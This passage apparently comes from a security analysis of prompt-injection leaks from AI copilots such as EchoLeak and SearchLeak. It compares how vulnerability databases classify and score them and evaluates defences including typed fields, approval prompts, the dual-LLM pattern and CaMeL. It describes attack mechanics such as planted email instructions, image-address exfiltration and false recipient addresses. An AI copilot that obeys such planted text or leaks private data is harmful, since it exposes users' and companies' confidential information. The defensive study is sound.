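Companies often use public databases to decide which security flaws to deal with first. Those databases were designed for ordinary software, where a flaw sits in a particular piece of code and a new version removes it. Leaks from copilots fit this format badly, and their official records differ from one another more than the attacks do.

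### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and techniques

Several systems describe security flaws, each for a different purpose.

| System | What an entry describes | EchoLeak's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) | A type of mistake | CWE-74, injection |
| Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) | One flaw in a product | CVE-2025-32711 |
| Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) | Severity, from 0 to 10 | 9.3 or 7.5 |
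| OWASP's list for LLM applications | A kind of risk | LLM01, prompt injection |
| MITRE ATLAS | A technique that attackers use against AI systems | Indirect prompt injection |

CWE lists weaknesses, so a scope violation, which is an event, does not belong in it. The corresponding weakness would be the lack of any control outside the model that limits how an outsider's text affects private data. CWE has no entry for this. The closest older entry is CWE-441, which covers programs that act as an unintended intermediary, or confused deputy.

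OWASP has separate entries for disclosing sensitive information and carelessly handling a model's output, and EchoLeak involved both. ATLAS likewise separates planting instructions from extracting data. Combining such entries describes EchoLeak fairly well but omits that the email's sender had no right to read the data.

### What it would mean to neutralise an email

CWE has an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427. According to GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, it covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that keeps the model from distinguishing users' input from the developer's directives. MITRE added the entry in November 2024, about seven months before the EchoLeak record appeared. Microsoft still filed EchoLeak under CWE-74, the general injection entry, and later chose CWE-77, command injection, for SearchLeak and CoSnitch.

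GCVE, a European vulnerability database, lists 19 vulnerabilities under CWE-1427, the latest from October 2026. The list omits the best-known Copilot leaks, so it undercounts prompt injections.

The vulnerabilities that do appear there have little in common beyond the way in:

- In GitLab, a signed-in user could add text to an AI agent's instructions and cause commands to run in other users' names.
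- In MoviePilot, a media program, instructions on a web page could make the assistant run commands on the computer that hosts it.
- In Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a crafted prompt could switch off the request for human consent before code ran.
- In Context7, which supplies programming documentation through MCP, planted instructions could make a coding agent send out passwords and delete files.

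Context7 is the most similar to EchoLeak. The Amazon flaw is partly an ordinary permission error, since the model could pass along a setting that disabled the consent step. CWE-1427 groups all of these flaws by how the attacker's text arrived, whether or not private data was at risk.

The word "neutralization" in the entry's title comes from defenses against older attacks, where it means something exact, such as escaping an angle bracket or deleting a forged separator. The EchoLeak email was ordinary prose and had no such characters to escape or delete.

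One could instead define neutralisation by its effect. In the notation of the stricter definition, a text u is neutral for a request r if F(r, u) belongs to A(r), meaning the data goes only where the request allows. Whether a text is neutral then depends on the whole copilot, so the same email could be harmless in a copilot that cannot send data out and dangerous in one that loads images. A developer who reads CWE-1427 as advice to clean up incoming text would overlook what the rest of the copilot does with it.

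### Calculating EchoLeak's two scores

GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists two CVSS scores for EchoLeak. Microsoft rated it 9.3 (critical), and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rated it 7.5 (high). Both scores use CVSS 3.1, which turns eight judgements about a flaw into a number.

Four of the judgements concern how easy the attack is. Microsoft and the NVD agree that an attacker can reach Copilot over a network, that the attack is not complex, that the attacker needs no account and that no user has to take part. Each answer has a fixed weight:

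exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.887

Three more concern the harm to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A), where integrity means protection against unauthorised changes. High harm has a weight of 0.56, low harm 0.22 and no harm 0. The formula combines them as

b = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)

Both assessments give EchoLeak high harm to confidentiality and none to availability. The NVD also finds no harm to integrity, so b is 0.56. It treats the last metric, called Scope, as unchanged, which gives

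impact = 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.595

score = 3.887 + 3.595 = 7.482, rounded up to 7.5

Microsoft finds low harm to integrity, so b is 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 = 0.6568. It also treats Scope as changed, which requires a different formula:

impact = 7.52 × (b − 0.029) − 3.25 × (b − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 4.717

score = 1.08 × (3.887 + 4.717) ≈ 9.292, rounded up to 9.3

The two scores differ only because Microsoft and the NVD rated integrity and Scope differently. If the NVD had adopted only Microsoft's integrity rating, its score would have been 8.2, and if it had adopted only the Scope rating, 8.6. Critical scores start at 9.0, so EchoLeak is critical only if Microsoft is right about both.

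Microsoft's view of integrity seems reasonable, because the planted email changed Copilot's answer and stopped it from citing a source. The NVD's view fits an attack that copies data without changing the originals.

### Scope in CVSS and in "scope violation"

Microsoft's *CVE-2026-32193 Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, the record for ChatMate, describes a CVSS scope change as harm to resources beyond those managed by the vulnerable component's security authority. Scope in this sense does not depend on what a user authorised. ChatMate involved a scope change because the attacker's code started in a container, an isolated environment for running programs, and took control of the machine that hosted it.

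EchoLeak is harder to judge. Scope changed if Copilot and the mailbox are separate components under separate authorities, because the flaw in one harmed the other, but not if Microsoft 365 is a single authority that controls access to both. The two vectors (the coded lists of judgements behind the scores) don't include reasons, so the disagreement may come from different views of Copilot's boundaries.

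Aim uses "scope" to describe an outsider's influence on private data, which can occur entirely within one authority. In CVSS, a container escape changes Scope even though it involves no language model. The metric therefore cannot be used to find scope violations in a database. CVSS 4.0 dropped Scope and scores harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems.

### Whether asking a question counts as taking part

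Microsoft and the NVD may both have been wrong to score EchoLeak as requiring no user interaction. CVSS 3.1 counts interaction as required if someone other than the attacker has to do something before the attack can succeed. In EchoLeak, the employee had to ask Copilot a question. Scorers usually count opening a web page as interaction, even though it is as ordinary as asking Copilot a question.

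Changing this one answer lowers its weight from 0.85 to 0.62 and exploitability to 2.835. Microsoft's score would fall from 9.3 to 8.2, and the NVD's from 7.5 to 6.5.

VulnCheck, the company that scored the MoviePilot vulnerability, entered user interaction as "required" under CVSS 3.1 and "passive" under CVSS 4.0. The passive option is for victims who only use the product normally, and it would fit EchoLeak well.

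### Six records from one vendor

The later leaks from Microsoft's assistants show how much such judgements can vary even within one company. Microsoft recorded SearchLeak as *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). Its record for CoSnitch doesn't use that name, but Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* (2026) links the record to the name. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24307* covers another leak from Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) lists the one through Copilot's page preview. The table gives Microsoft's own scores.

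| Leak | CVE | Weakness recorded | User interaction | Scope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | CVE-2025-32711 | Injection | None | Changed | 9.3 |
| Unnamed leak | CVE-2026-24307 | Poor input validation | Required | Changed | 9.3 |
| CoSnitch | CVE-2026-24301 | Command injection | Required | Unchanged | 8.8 |
| ChatMate | CVE-2026-32193 | Path traversal | None | Changed | 8.8 |
| SearchLeak | CVE-2026-42824 | Command injection | Required | Unchanged | 6.5 |
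| Page preview | CVE-2026-24299 | Command injection | Required | Unchanged | 5.3 |

SearchLeak scored 2.8 points lower than EchoLeak, although both took private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot through an image address and a trusted relay. SearchLeak required the victim to click a link, which accounts for 1.1 points of the difference. The other 1.7 points come from Microsoft deciding that SearchLeak did not change Scope or affect integrity.

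The NVD scored SearchLeak at 7.5. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) reports that the NVD assessed the attack as needing no user interaction, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-46401* (2026) lists the 7.5 score with user interaction set to none. That assessment looks like a mistake, because the victim has to click the attacker's link. As a result, SearchLeak received the same NVD score as EchoLeak, which needed no click.

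CoSnitch and SearchLeak both began with a link containing a prompt, and Microsoft classified both as command injection leading to information disclosure. But Microsoft's vector for CoSnitch also includes high harm to integrity and availability, which raises the score from 6.5 to 8.8. CoSnitch, which affected the consumer product, therefore scores much higher than SearchLeak, which affected the workplace product. Some harm to integrity is plausible, because CoSnitch could save an attacker's instructions in Copilot's memory. High harm to availability is harder to explain, since the published attack did not stop anyone from using Copilot.

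The page preview leak scored lowest because Microsoft judged the attack to be complex. That seems fair, since the user had to switch to the preview before any data leaked.

Microsoft also gives flaws its own severity label, separate from CVSS. It labelled SearchLeak, CoSnitch and ChatMate "Critical", although SearchLeak's CVSS score of 6.5 is only medium. According to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026), SearchLeak's scores "ran lower and disagreed". A company that prioritizes its work by CVSS score would treat SearchLeak as much less urgent than one that uses Microsoft's label.

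CISA makes its own assessments, and it also had trouble rating CoSnitch. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24301* (2026) shows that CISA first rated the technical impact as partial, changed it to total on 27 August and changed it back the next day. For EchoLeak, CISA settled on total.

### Which part of the attack gets the record

ChatMate's record covers only the sandbox flaw, a path traversal in a Microsoft service for running containers. A path traversal lets an attacker reach files or services outside the permitted location. The record does not mention Copilot, a document or a prompt. In a post reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-47061* (2026), however, the researcher listed prompt injection as the first of the attack's five steps.

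The score has the same limit. Microsoft assumed an attacker who could already run code in a container and had some privileges there, which is correct for the path traversal. An outsider with a hostile document starts with neither. The whole chain would score 9.6 if it were treated as a single network attack that requires no account but does require a user to ask a question, assuming the earlier steps had low attack complexity. CVSS allows chains to be scored this way, although a CVE record normally describes one flaw.

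Microsoft's record for SearchLeak has the opposite gap. It mentions only command injection, while SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes three weaknesses: the prompt in the link, the race condition in displaying the answer and the relay through Bing. An engineer who read only Microsoft's record would not learn that a late display check and a trusted relay had let the data out, which are the weaknesses another company could look for in its own products.

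The number of CVEs is a poor guide to how often scope violations occur. CVE rules call for separate identifiers when flaws can be fixed independently. SearchLeak's display error and Bing relay could have been fixed independently, but all of SearchLeak shares one number. ReLeak had one entry point, an outsider's email, and three ways out. AIAIAI.FYI describes these as separate attack paths, each with its own repair date, so ReLeak would count as three flaws by repairs but one by entry points. Reprompt reportedly had no CVE number when Varonis disclosed it.

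Automated databases can mislead readers about Copilot flaws because Microsoft fixes them on its own servers. Microsoft says it has fully mitigated CoSnitch and that users need do nothing. But OpenCVE's AI-generated summary, written three days after the record appeared, says there is no fix and suggests blocking Copilot until one arrives. On 16 November 2026, 18 months after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, a statistical forecast gave the flaw a 7.2% chance of exploitation within 30 days, higher than for about 94% of vulnerabilities.

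### What reward programmes pay for

Many companies pay outside researchers who report flaws privately. Forkast reports a $48,000 payment for ChatMate, the largest published reward among these Microsoft cases. That is more than the $30,000 maximum Microsoft advertised for Copilot flaws in 2025. The record lists the flaw under Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, so much of the payment was probably for the sandbox escape.

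AI companies generally expect a report to show harm to a user, not just an odd answer. Google's AI programme, which opened in October 2025, covers attacks that take unauthorised actions in a victim's account or leak the victim's sensitive data. It offered up to $20,000 for the most serious flaws in its main products, or $30,000 with bonuses. It excluded jailbreaks and other problems with what a model says, which Google prefers users to report through the product. Under those rules, a researcher could expect payment for an attack like GeminiJack but not for a flattering summary of a supplier's email.

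OpenAI announced a programme for safety flaws in March 2026. It accepts cases where an outsider's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, if the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks alone do not qualify. Anthropic's 2025 safety programme focused instead on universal jailbreaks, which defeat a model's safeguards across many subjects, paying up to $25,000 for them. A leak like EchoLeak would presumably have gone through Anthropic's ordinary security reporting process.

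A threshold for reproducibility spares a company from investigating attacks that worked once by chance. But 50% is high for an attack that costs almost nothing to repeat. If an email has a 10% chance of making a copilot leak, and attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 20 has a

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

chance of at least one success. The flaw would fail OpenAI's test and still be worth exploiting. A programme could instead ask how many attempts an attacker needs and whether the victim would notice the failures.

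### Whether prompt injection is itself a vulnerability

Rules that pay only for harm fit security researcher Joseph Thacker's view that prompt injection is a delivery method, not a vulnerability. On this view, the vulnerability is whatever the injected text can exploit. For EchoLeak, that would be the link redaction gap and the Teams relay, and for ChatMate, the path traversal.

This makes practical sense because engineers can find a relay, close it and test that it stays closed, whereas nobody can yet guarantee that a model will ignore every planted instruction. A company that treats each new wording as a new vulnerability could pay several bounties for the same open relay. A report labeled only "prompt injection" doesn't give the developer a specific fix, and may lead the company to train the model against one email and consider the problem solved.

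This view is hard to apply to attacks that use no faulty component. When Copilot for Word copied hidden instructions from a source document into a new one, it was supposed to both read the source and write the draft. Similarly, no component is faulty when a supplier's email makes a copilot leave an internal memo out of a comparison. In both cases the user receives a document that an outsider secretly altered, but there is no relay to close, so if the injection isn't the vulnerability, neither case has one.

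Treating injection as a vulnerability in its own right brings different problems, because almost every copilot would have one and its record might stay open indefinitely. Researchers usually keep a flaw private until the vendor has repaired it or a deadline has passed, but that practice is meant for flaws that can be repaired. The flaw in Copilot for Word still had no general repair when it became public. Early disclosure is easier to justify in such cases, because customers can at least restrict which documents the copilot reads.

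CWE and CVE already distinguish the two things in dispute, weaknesses and vulnerabilities. A model's tendency to follow planted text is a weakness, and it becomes a vulnerability in a particular product when it lets an outsider do something the product should prevent. Thacker is right that a useful report has to identify what the outsider can do. But the attack need not depend on a second bug, and blocking a route by which data can leak does not remove the weakness that made the route dangerous.

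A CVE record can list more than one weakness, so Microsoft could have filed SearchLeak under CWE-1427 for the prompt injection, CWE-362 for the race condition and CWE-918 for the relay through Bing. Customers could then have checked which of the three the fix removed.

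## Tasks that need both untrusted input and private data

A vendor could remove the weakness behind these leaks by never putting an outsider's text and private data in the same model call, but the copilot could then no longer handle requests that need both. How much usefulness it would lose depends on how common those requests are.

### How far a task depends on what the copilot reads

One way to sort requests is to ask whether an assistant could decide on all its actions before reading anything. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, call a task data independent if a single sequence of tool calls, with a single final response, would solve it whatever the user's mailbox and files contain. If S(d) is the set of sequences that solve the task when the data is d, a task is data independent when

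some sequence belongs to S(d) for every possible d

All other tasks are data dependent.

"Send my top three emails to a colleague on Slack" is data independent in their scheme because the assistant fetches three emails and sends one message whatever the emails say. The message text does vary, so the classification only makes sense if the assistant can refer to the emails by a label without reading them. Checking the emails for a meeting request and adding any meeting to the calendar is data dependent because the assistant adds a meeting only if it finds a request.

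The researchers split the data-independent tasks into two groups for their evaluation. In the first group, no model has to read the retrieved text. In the second, which includes tasks such as writing a summary, the steps are fixed but a model has to read the text, and a separate model without tools can do that. The researchers then sorted by hand the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office suite, travel booking, a bank and Slack.

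| Environment | Fixed steps, no reading | Fixed steps, a separate model reads | Steps depend on the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office suite | 47.5% | 47.5% | 5% |
| Travel | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Banking | 18.7% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 19% | 38.1% | 42.9% |

The three classes contain about 26, 51 and 20 of the 97 tasks, so roughly four in five tasks have fixed steps. The mix in a benchmark may differ from what employees ask of a copilot. Sorting the tasks also involves judgement, and the published list puts one Slack task in two classes.

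Some data-dependent tasks need very little from the text. In the calendar example, a separate model can answer yes or no to whether an email requests a meeting, and the assistant can continue from that answer. Other tasks need the text itself, including many of the banking tasks, which tell the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES, the researchers' own system, is designed to prevent untrusted text from triggering actions such as a bank transfer, so it blocks most of these tasks. With OpenAI's o1 model, FIDES completed 56.2% of the banking tasks, compared with 96.2% for an unprotected assistant.

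Fixed steps do not rule out a scope violation. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that has to send today's schedule to the user's boss. A hostile calendar entry cannot add a recipient, but it can rewrite the message. Costa and colleagues likewise note that an email could make the separate model return an empty summary. For each request, one therefore also has to check whether any single step needs both an outsider's text and data the outsider is not allowed to read.

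### Five ordinary requests

| Request | Steps | Can a copilot keep the text and the data apart? |
|---|---|---|
| Find a meeting time | Depend on the other person's reply, through a list of times | Yes |
| Summarise the inbox | Fixed | Yes, with a separate summary of each email |
| Prepare for a client call | Fixed, unless the emails show what else to look up | Not if the briefing compares the client's claims with internal notes |
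| Answer a customer from a price list | Fixed for a simple price question | Yes for a standard quote, no for a negotiation |
| "Do what this email asks" | Depend on the content | Only for a few foreseeable requests |

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, built an assistant for the meeting request. One model reads the other person's emails and returns only time slots from a fixed set. A second model, which has the user's calendar, receives the slots but not the emails. In tests with simulated calendars, every private event contained a marker phrase, and an attack counted as successful if the phrase appeared in an outgoing email. No attack succeeded against this design.

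The design also copies a description of the meeting from the emails into the calendar, without showing it to the model that has access to the calendar. This protects the current task but leaves an outsider's words in the user's calendar, where a copilot might retrieve them for a later question.

For the inbox, the copilot could summarise each email in a separate model call and join the results with ordinary code. A hostile email could then corrupt only its own summary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a similar approach to finding invoices, in which a model checks one file at a time and answers yes or no. At worst, a hostile file is misclassified as an invoice. For summaries, the disadvantage is that no model sees more than one email, so none could link three emails about the same late delivery.

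The briefing for a client call is harder to divide. Much of its value comes from checking what the client says against internal records, so one model has to read both. As in the supplier comparison, the client's email could make the model play down an internal warning even though only the employee sees the result.

An employee who tells a copilot to do what an email asks lets the sender choose the action. Limiting the copilot to a short list of permitted actions can restore some control. Costa and colleagues give the example of scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office reply or forwarding an email. The copilot would have to return any other request to the employee.

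### The price enquiry in full

In the earlier enquiry about 200 desks, the salesperson's copilot drafts a reply using a price list with a list price of £400 and a minimum of £310. The customer's email must influence the reply in some ways, or it would not answer the customer's question.

| Decision | Should the customer's email influence it? |
|---|---|
| Which product to look up, and how many | Yes |
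| Which other files to open | No |
| Whether to reveal the £310 minimum | No |
| Who receives the reply | No, apart from showing which customer is asking |
| Whether to offer a discount for 200 desks | The salesperson's request does not settle it |
| Whether to check stock and promise a delivery date | The request does not settle it |
| Whether to copy in a purchasing manager the email names | The request does not settle it |

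By choosing this email, the salesperson authorised a reply to its sender, but not to any other address in the text or in the reply-to field, which the sender can set freely.

The undecided cases give an attacker the most opportunity. "Draft a reply" could mean quoting £80,000 at list price or offering a discount that brings the total close to £62,000. Copying in a purchasing manager is routine, but it is also an easy way for an attacker to get a quote sent to a stranger.

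A narrower version of the task avoids most of these choices by using typed fields, which accept only one kind of value, such as a whole number or an item from a fixed list:

1. A model without tools reads the email. It returns a product from the catalogue, a quantity from 1 to 10,000 and a type of question from a short list.
2. Ordinary code looks up the list price. It has no access to the minimum.
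3. The code puts the total of £80,000 into a standard reply, addressed to the customer's address in the company's records.
4. The salesperson edits the reply and sends it.

A hostile email could still produce a quote for the wrong product, but the customer could get that quote by asking. The email cannot reach the £310. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar defence for a chatbot that sells cars. The system turns the customer's request into a database query and then removes the request from the context, so any instruction to give a large discount is gone before the model writes its answer.

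The fields need tight limits because a long enough number can encode any text, despite Jacob and colleagues' argument that a number cannot contain an instruction. They cap the length of lists for a similar reason, and the cap on quantity serves the same purpose here. Typed fields can also contain false information, since a false delivery time is still a valid number. Jacob and colleagues exclude false information from the attacks they try to stop.

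This version would also miss part of what the customer wrote. If he wants the same finish as last year and offers a two-year contract in return for a better price, none of the three fields can record these details, so the salesperson has to deal with them herself.

If she wants the copilot to negotiate, it needs the minimum price and the customer's arguments together. It could then leak the minimum even without a planted instruction. Suppose it says yes to every price at or above the minimum and no to every price below it. A customer who knows the list price is £400 has at most 400 whole-pound possibilities to consider, and each answer can halve the number that remain:

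log₂ 400 ≈ 8.6

Nine questions would therefore reveal the minimum exactly. The company could instead set a rule of 10% off any order above 100 desks and let the copilot quote £72,000. The copilot would then never need the minimum, but it would no longer be negotiating.

### Does the feature have to go?

These examples suggest an argument that some scope violations are unavoidable:

1. Some useful tasks need a result that depends on both an outsider's text and private data the outsider may not read.
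2. If one model reads both as free text, nobody can guarantee that the text will influence the use of the data only in the intended ways.
3. The user's request does not specify all the intended ways, so a check outside the model cannot reliably supply the missing guarantee.
4. A copilot that performs these tasks can therefore always commit some scope violations, and the only way to rule them out is to remove the feature.

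The client briefing and the negotiation support the first premise, and the second premise fits the evidence on injection defences so far. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly argue that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. But the second premise applies only when one model reads both the untrusted input and the private data as free text, and neither the meeting request nor the standard quote requires that.

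The third premise is the easiest to challenge, because people can give more specific instructions. The company can state that customers may see list prices, and the salesperson can add "no discount" to her request. But nobody can settle every such question in advance, and settling many of them would defeat the purpose of delegating the task.

The conclusion therefore holds for open-ended requests but not for many narrower copilot tasks. A vendor could replace "answer this customer" with a few specific functions and leave the rest to a person. The remaining work would still need both untrusted input and private data, and the usual safeguard is to have the user approve each message before it is sent. Meta's Rule of Two relies on such approval, but Meta concedes that it is a poor fit for some popular uses, such as agents that work in the background.

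### What the user needs to see

Approval is meaningful consent only if the user knows what she is approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that some products ask whether to allow an action but give no context. Most approval prompts in commercial use show a raw command on a single line.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example close to the price enquiry. Alex asks an agent to handle his unanswered emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is not yet allowed to see them. After the agent has read both emails, its reply to Marco might include the figures. Only Alex may read both emails, so the agent should not send the reply without asking him. Microsoft suggests that the confirmation prompt could highlight where untrusted data came from, or which data the agent is about to share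 more widely and with whom.

In the desk example, a useful prompt would tell the salesperson that the reply is going to an outside address and contains £310, a figure from the minimum-price column, which only the sales team may read. Ordinary code should write this prompt, because if the model that read a hostile email also describes the action, the attacker can influence the description. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates such attacks, in which reviewers see a harmless-looking summary.

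Approval has limits even when the prompt is accurate. The salesperson can spot £310 in a draft, but an employee who approves a client briefing cannot see the warning that the model left out. The person approving may also lack the authority to do so, as when the salesperson approves a discount that only a manager may offer.

Existing tools provide only part of this information. Microsoft's software for building agents now includes an experimental version of FIDES that can turn a blocked action into a request for approval. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) says the request names the tool and the label that caused the block, but lists "Approvals are coarse" among the current limitations.

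### What happens when the prompts keep coming

The best figures on habitual approval come from programming assistants. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of habit, because most of the commands are probably harmless. The experiment mentioned earlier, in which most paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command, is stronger evidence. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check that Anthropic was promoting blocked 89% of the same commands.

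The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user would. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual actions. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because it looks unsafe, but they are evidently reading it. A draft email may get similar attention, since the sender cares what it says, though Anthropic did not test this.

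Uninformative prompts make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt did not make the action's effect clear. For example, a user might approve a routine-looking command to run a setup script without knowing what the script contains.

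Repeated approval is also poor evidence that users trust the assistant. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that users may instead approve requests because of habit, fatigue or the need to keep working. When one interviewee refused several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still within the intended limit.

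An obvious response is to ask for approval less often. According to the Singapore Consensus, Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Automated review could handle more of the routine decisions, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some cases of agents exceeding their authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. The salesperson's request is similarly ambiguous about discounts.

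For the price list, how often the copilot asks for approval depends on how precisely the company defines what is private. Customers aren't allowed to open the list, so a copilot that asks before sending any data the recipient can't read would ask about every quote. A salesperson who sends 30 quotes a day would get 30 prompts, almost all for harmless replies, and might well approve the one that reveals £310. If the company marks the list-price column as suitable for customers, the copilot can ask only when a reply uses other private data. The company can't prepare in the same way for "do what this email asks", because it doesn't know what the next email will ask for.

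## Keeping untrusted text away from the planning model

An approval prompt appears after a model has read the hostile email and chosen an action. A copilot could instead choose its actions first, using a model that never reads outsiders' text. Another model would read the email after the plan was fixed, so the email could not add a step.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing an assistant into three parts:

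- A privileged model reads the user's request, plans the work and calls tools. It never reads an email, a web page or anything else an outsider could have written.
- A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Developers should assume that an attacker may control anything it writes.
- A controller, which is ordinary code, runs the tools and stores the results under names such as `$VAR1`. It gives the privileged model the names but not the contents.

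If the user asks for a summary of her latest email, the three parts work as follows:

1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the reply as `$VAR2`.
3. The controller reports that the summary is ready, and the privileged model tells it to show `$VAR2` to the user.

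If the email contains an instruction to delete the mailbox, that instruction reaches only a model that cannot delete anything. Willison allows one exception to the use of names. When the quarantined model sorts text into fixed categories, the controller can check that the reply is one of those categories and pass the reply itself to the planning model.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". He expected such assistants to be harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single mistake that let an email's text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. A hostile email could also make the quarantined model write a summary that persuades the user to paste private data into an attacker's website.

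### How CaMeL runs a request

In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues identified another weakness. An attacker who cannot choose the assistant's actions may still choose the values those actions use, such as the address to which it sends a document. Their paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, presented a system called CaMeL to deal with this. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

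1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python, without seeing any of the user's data.
2. An interpreter built for CaMeL runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from free text, it calls the quarantined model, which has to return a value of a stated type, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches tags to every value and keeps track of which values came from which others. The tags record a value's sources and who may read it, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe.
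5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, its inputs and their tags, and allows or refuses the call. The system can ask the user to approve a call that the policy would otherwise refuse.

The "Ca" in CaMeL stands for "capabilities", its term for the tags. These tags describe data, whereas Hardy's capabilities are tokens that grant access to a resource.

The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before the tool has run. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) therefore had to add a full description of what each tool returns, which an ordinary agent can infer from the result. The quarantined model has an easier job and can be much smaller. Willison notes that it could even run on the user's own computer, so the company providing the privileged model would never receive the user's emails.

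### One request with two different emails

Suppose an employee tells her copilot, "Send the document Dana asked for to the address in her email." Dana works for a client. In simplified form, the privileged model might write this program:

```
email = get_latest_email(sender="Dana")
title = ask_quarantined("Which document does she want?", email, Text)
address = ask_quarantined("Where should it go?", email, EmailAddress)
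document = find_file(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

Dana wants the delivery schedule, a file that she and the employee may both read. In the normal case, her email gives her usual address. In the attack, she has forwarded a conversation in which an outsider inserted a line with a false new address for her.

| | Honest email | Planted address |
|---|---|---|
| `title` | Delivery schedule | Delivery schedule |
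| `address` | Dana's | The attacker's |
| Source of `address` | The email | The email |
| Permitted readers of `document` | The employee and Dana | The employee and Dana |
| With separation alone | Copilot sends the file to Dana | Copilot sends the file to the attacker |
| With a policy on readers | Copilot sends the file to Dana | Copilot refuses or asks the employee |

The copilot runs the same five lines both times. The planted address is a valid email address, so it passes a type check, and Willison's original controller would send the file. The false address doesn't have to be phrased as an instruction, which makes this the same kind of attack as the notice about the auditors' new address.

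A suitable CaMeL policy would allow the call only if

recipient ∈ permitted readers of the attachment

The attacker isn't a permitted reader, so the interpreter stops the call. It does not need to establish whether the email is lying.

For the same reason, the policy would also stop the call if Dana really had changed her address. It would often interrupt legitimate requests, because people commonly email a document to someone who does not yet have access to it. If the employee had never shared the schedule with Dana, the policy would require approval even to send it to her usual address.

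The outsider could plant a false title instead. If the email made the quarantined model return the name of a salary file, the policy would block the call, because Dana isn't allowed to read that file. But if the model returned the title of last year's delivery schedule, which Dana is allowed to read, the policy would permit the call. The document would go to the right person, but the outsider would have chosen which company file the copilot sent.

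### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, the benchmark whose tasks Costa and colleagues sorted by hand. Besides its 97 ordinary tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues list 35 attack goals. AgentDojo combines each task with each attack goal in the same environment, by planting instructions in the data the tools return:

(40 × 14) + (16 × 9) + (21 × 5) + (20 × 7) = 949 attacked tasks

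The terms are for the office suite, banking, Slack and travel. Researchers measure how many tasks an agent completes with and without attacks, and how often attacks succeed.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares several defences using GPT-4o. It uses CaMeL's published results because the researchers could not fully reproduce them. *Kairos* (2026) presents a rival defence and reports a run of CaMeL with CaMeL's policies switched on.

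| | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no defence (Bhagwatkar and colleagues) | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o with CaMeL (published results) | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |
| No defence (*Kairos*) | 87.0% | 72.0% | 28.3% |
| CaMeL with policies (*Kairos*) | 40.4% | 37.0% | 0.4% |

CaMeL blocked almost every attack but completed far fewer ordinary tasks. Under attack, it completed slightly more tasks with GPT-4o than the unprotected agent did, because attackers often diverted that agent from the user's task. The two GPT-4o rows come from different teams' runs, so the difference between them is approximate.

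Bhagwatkar and colleagues point out that CaMeL also takes a lot of work to implement, because it needs its own interpreter and policies written for each domain.

### The separate effects of the plan and the policies

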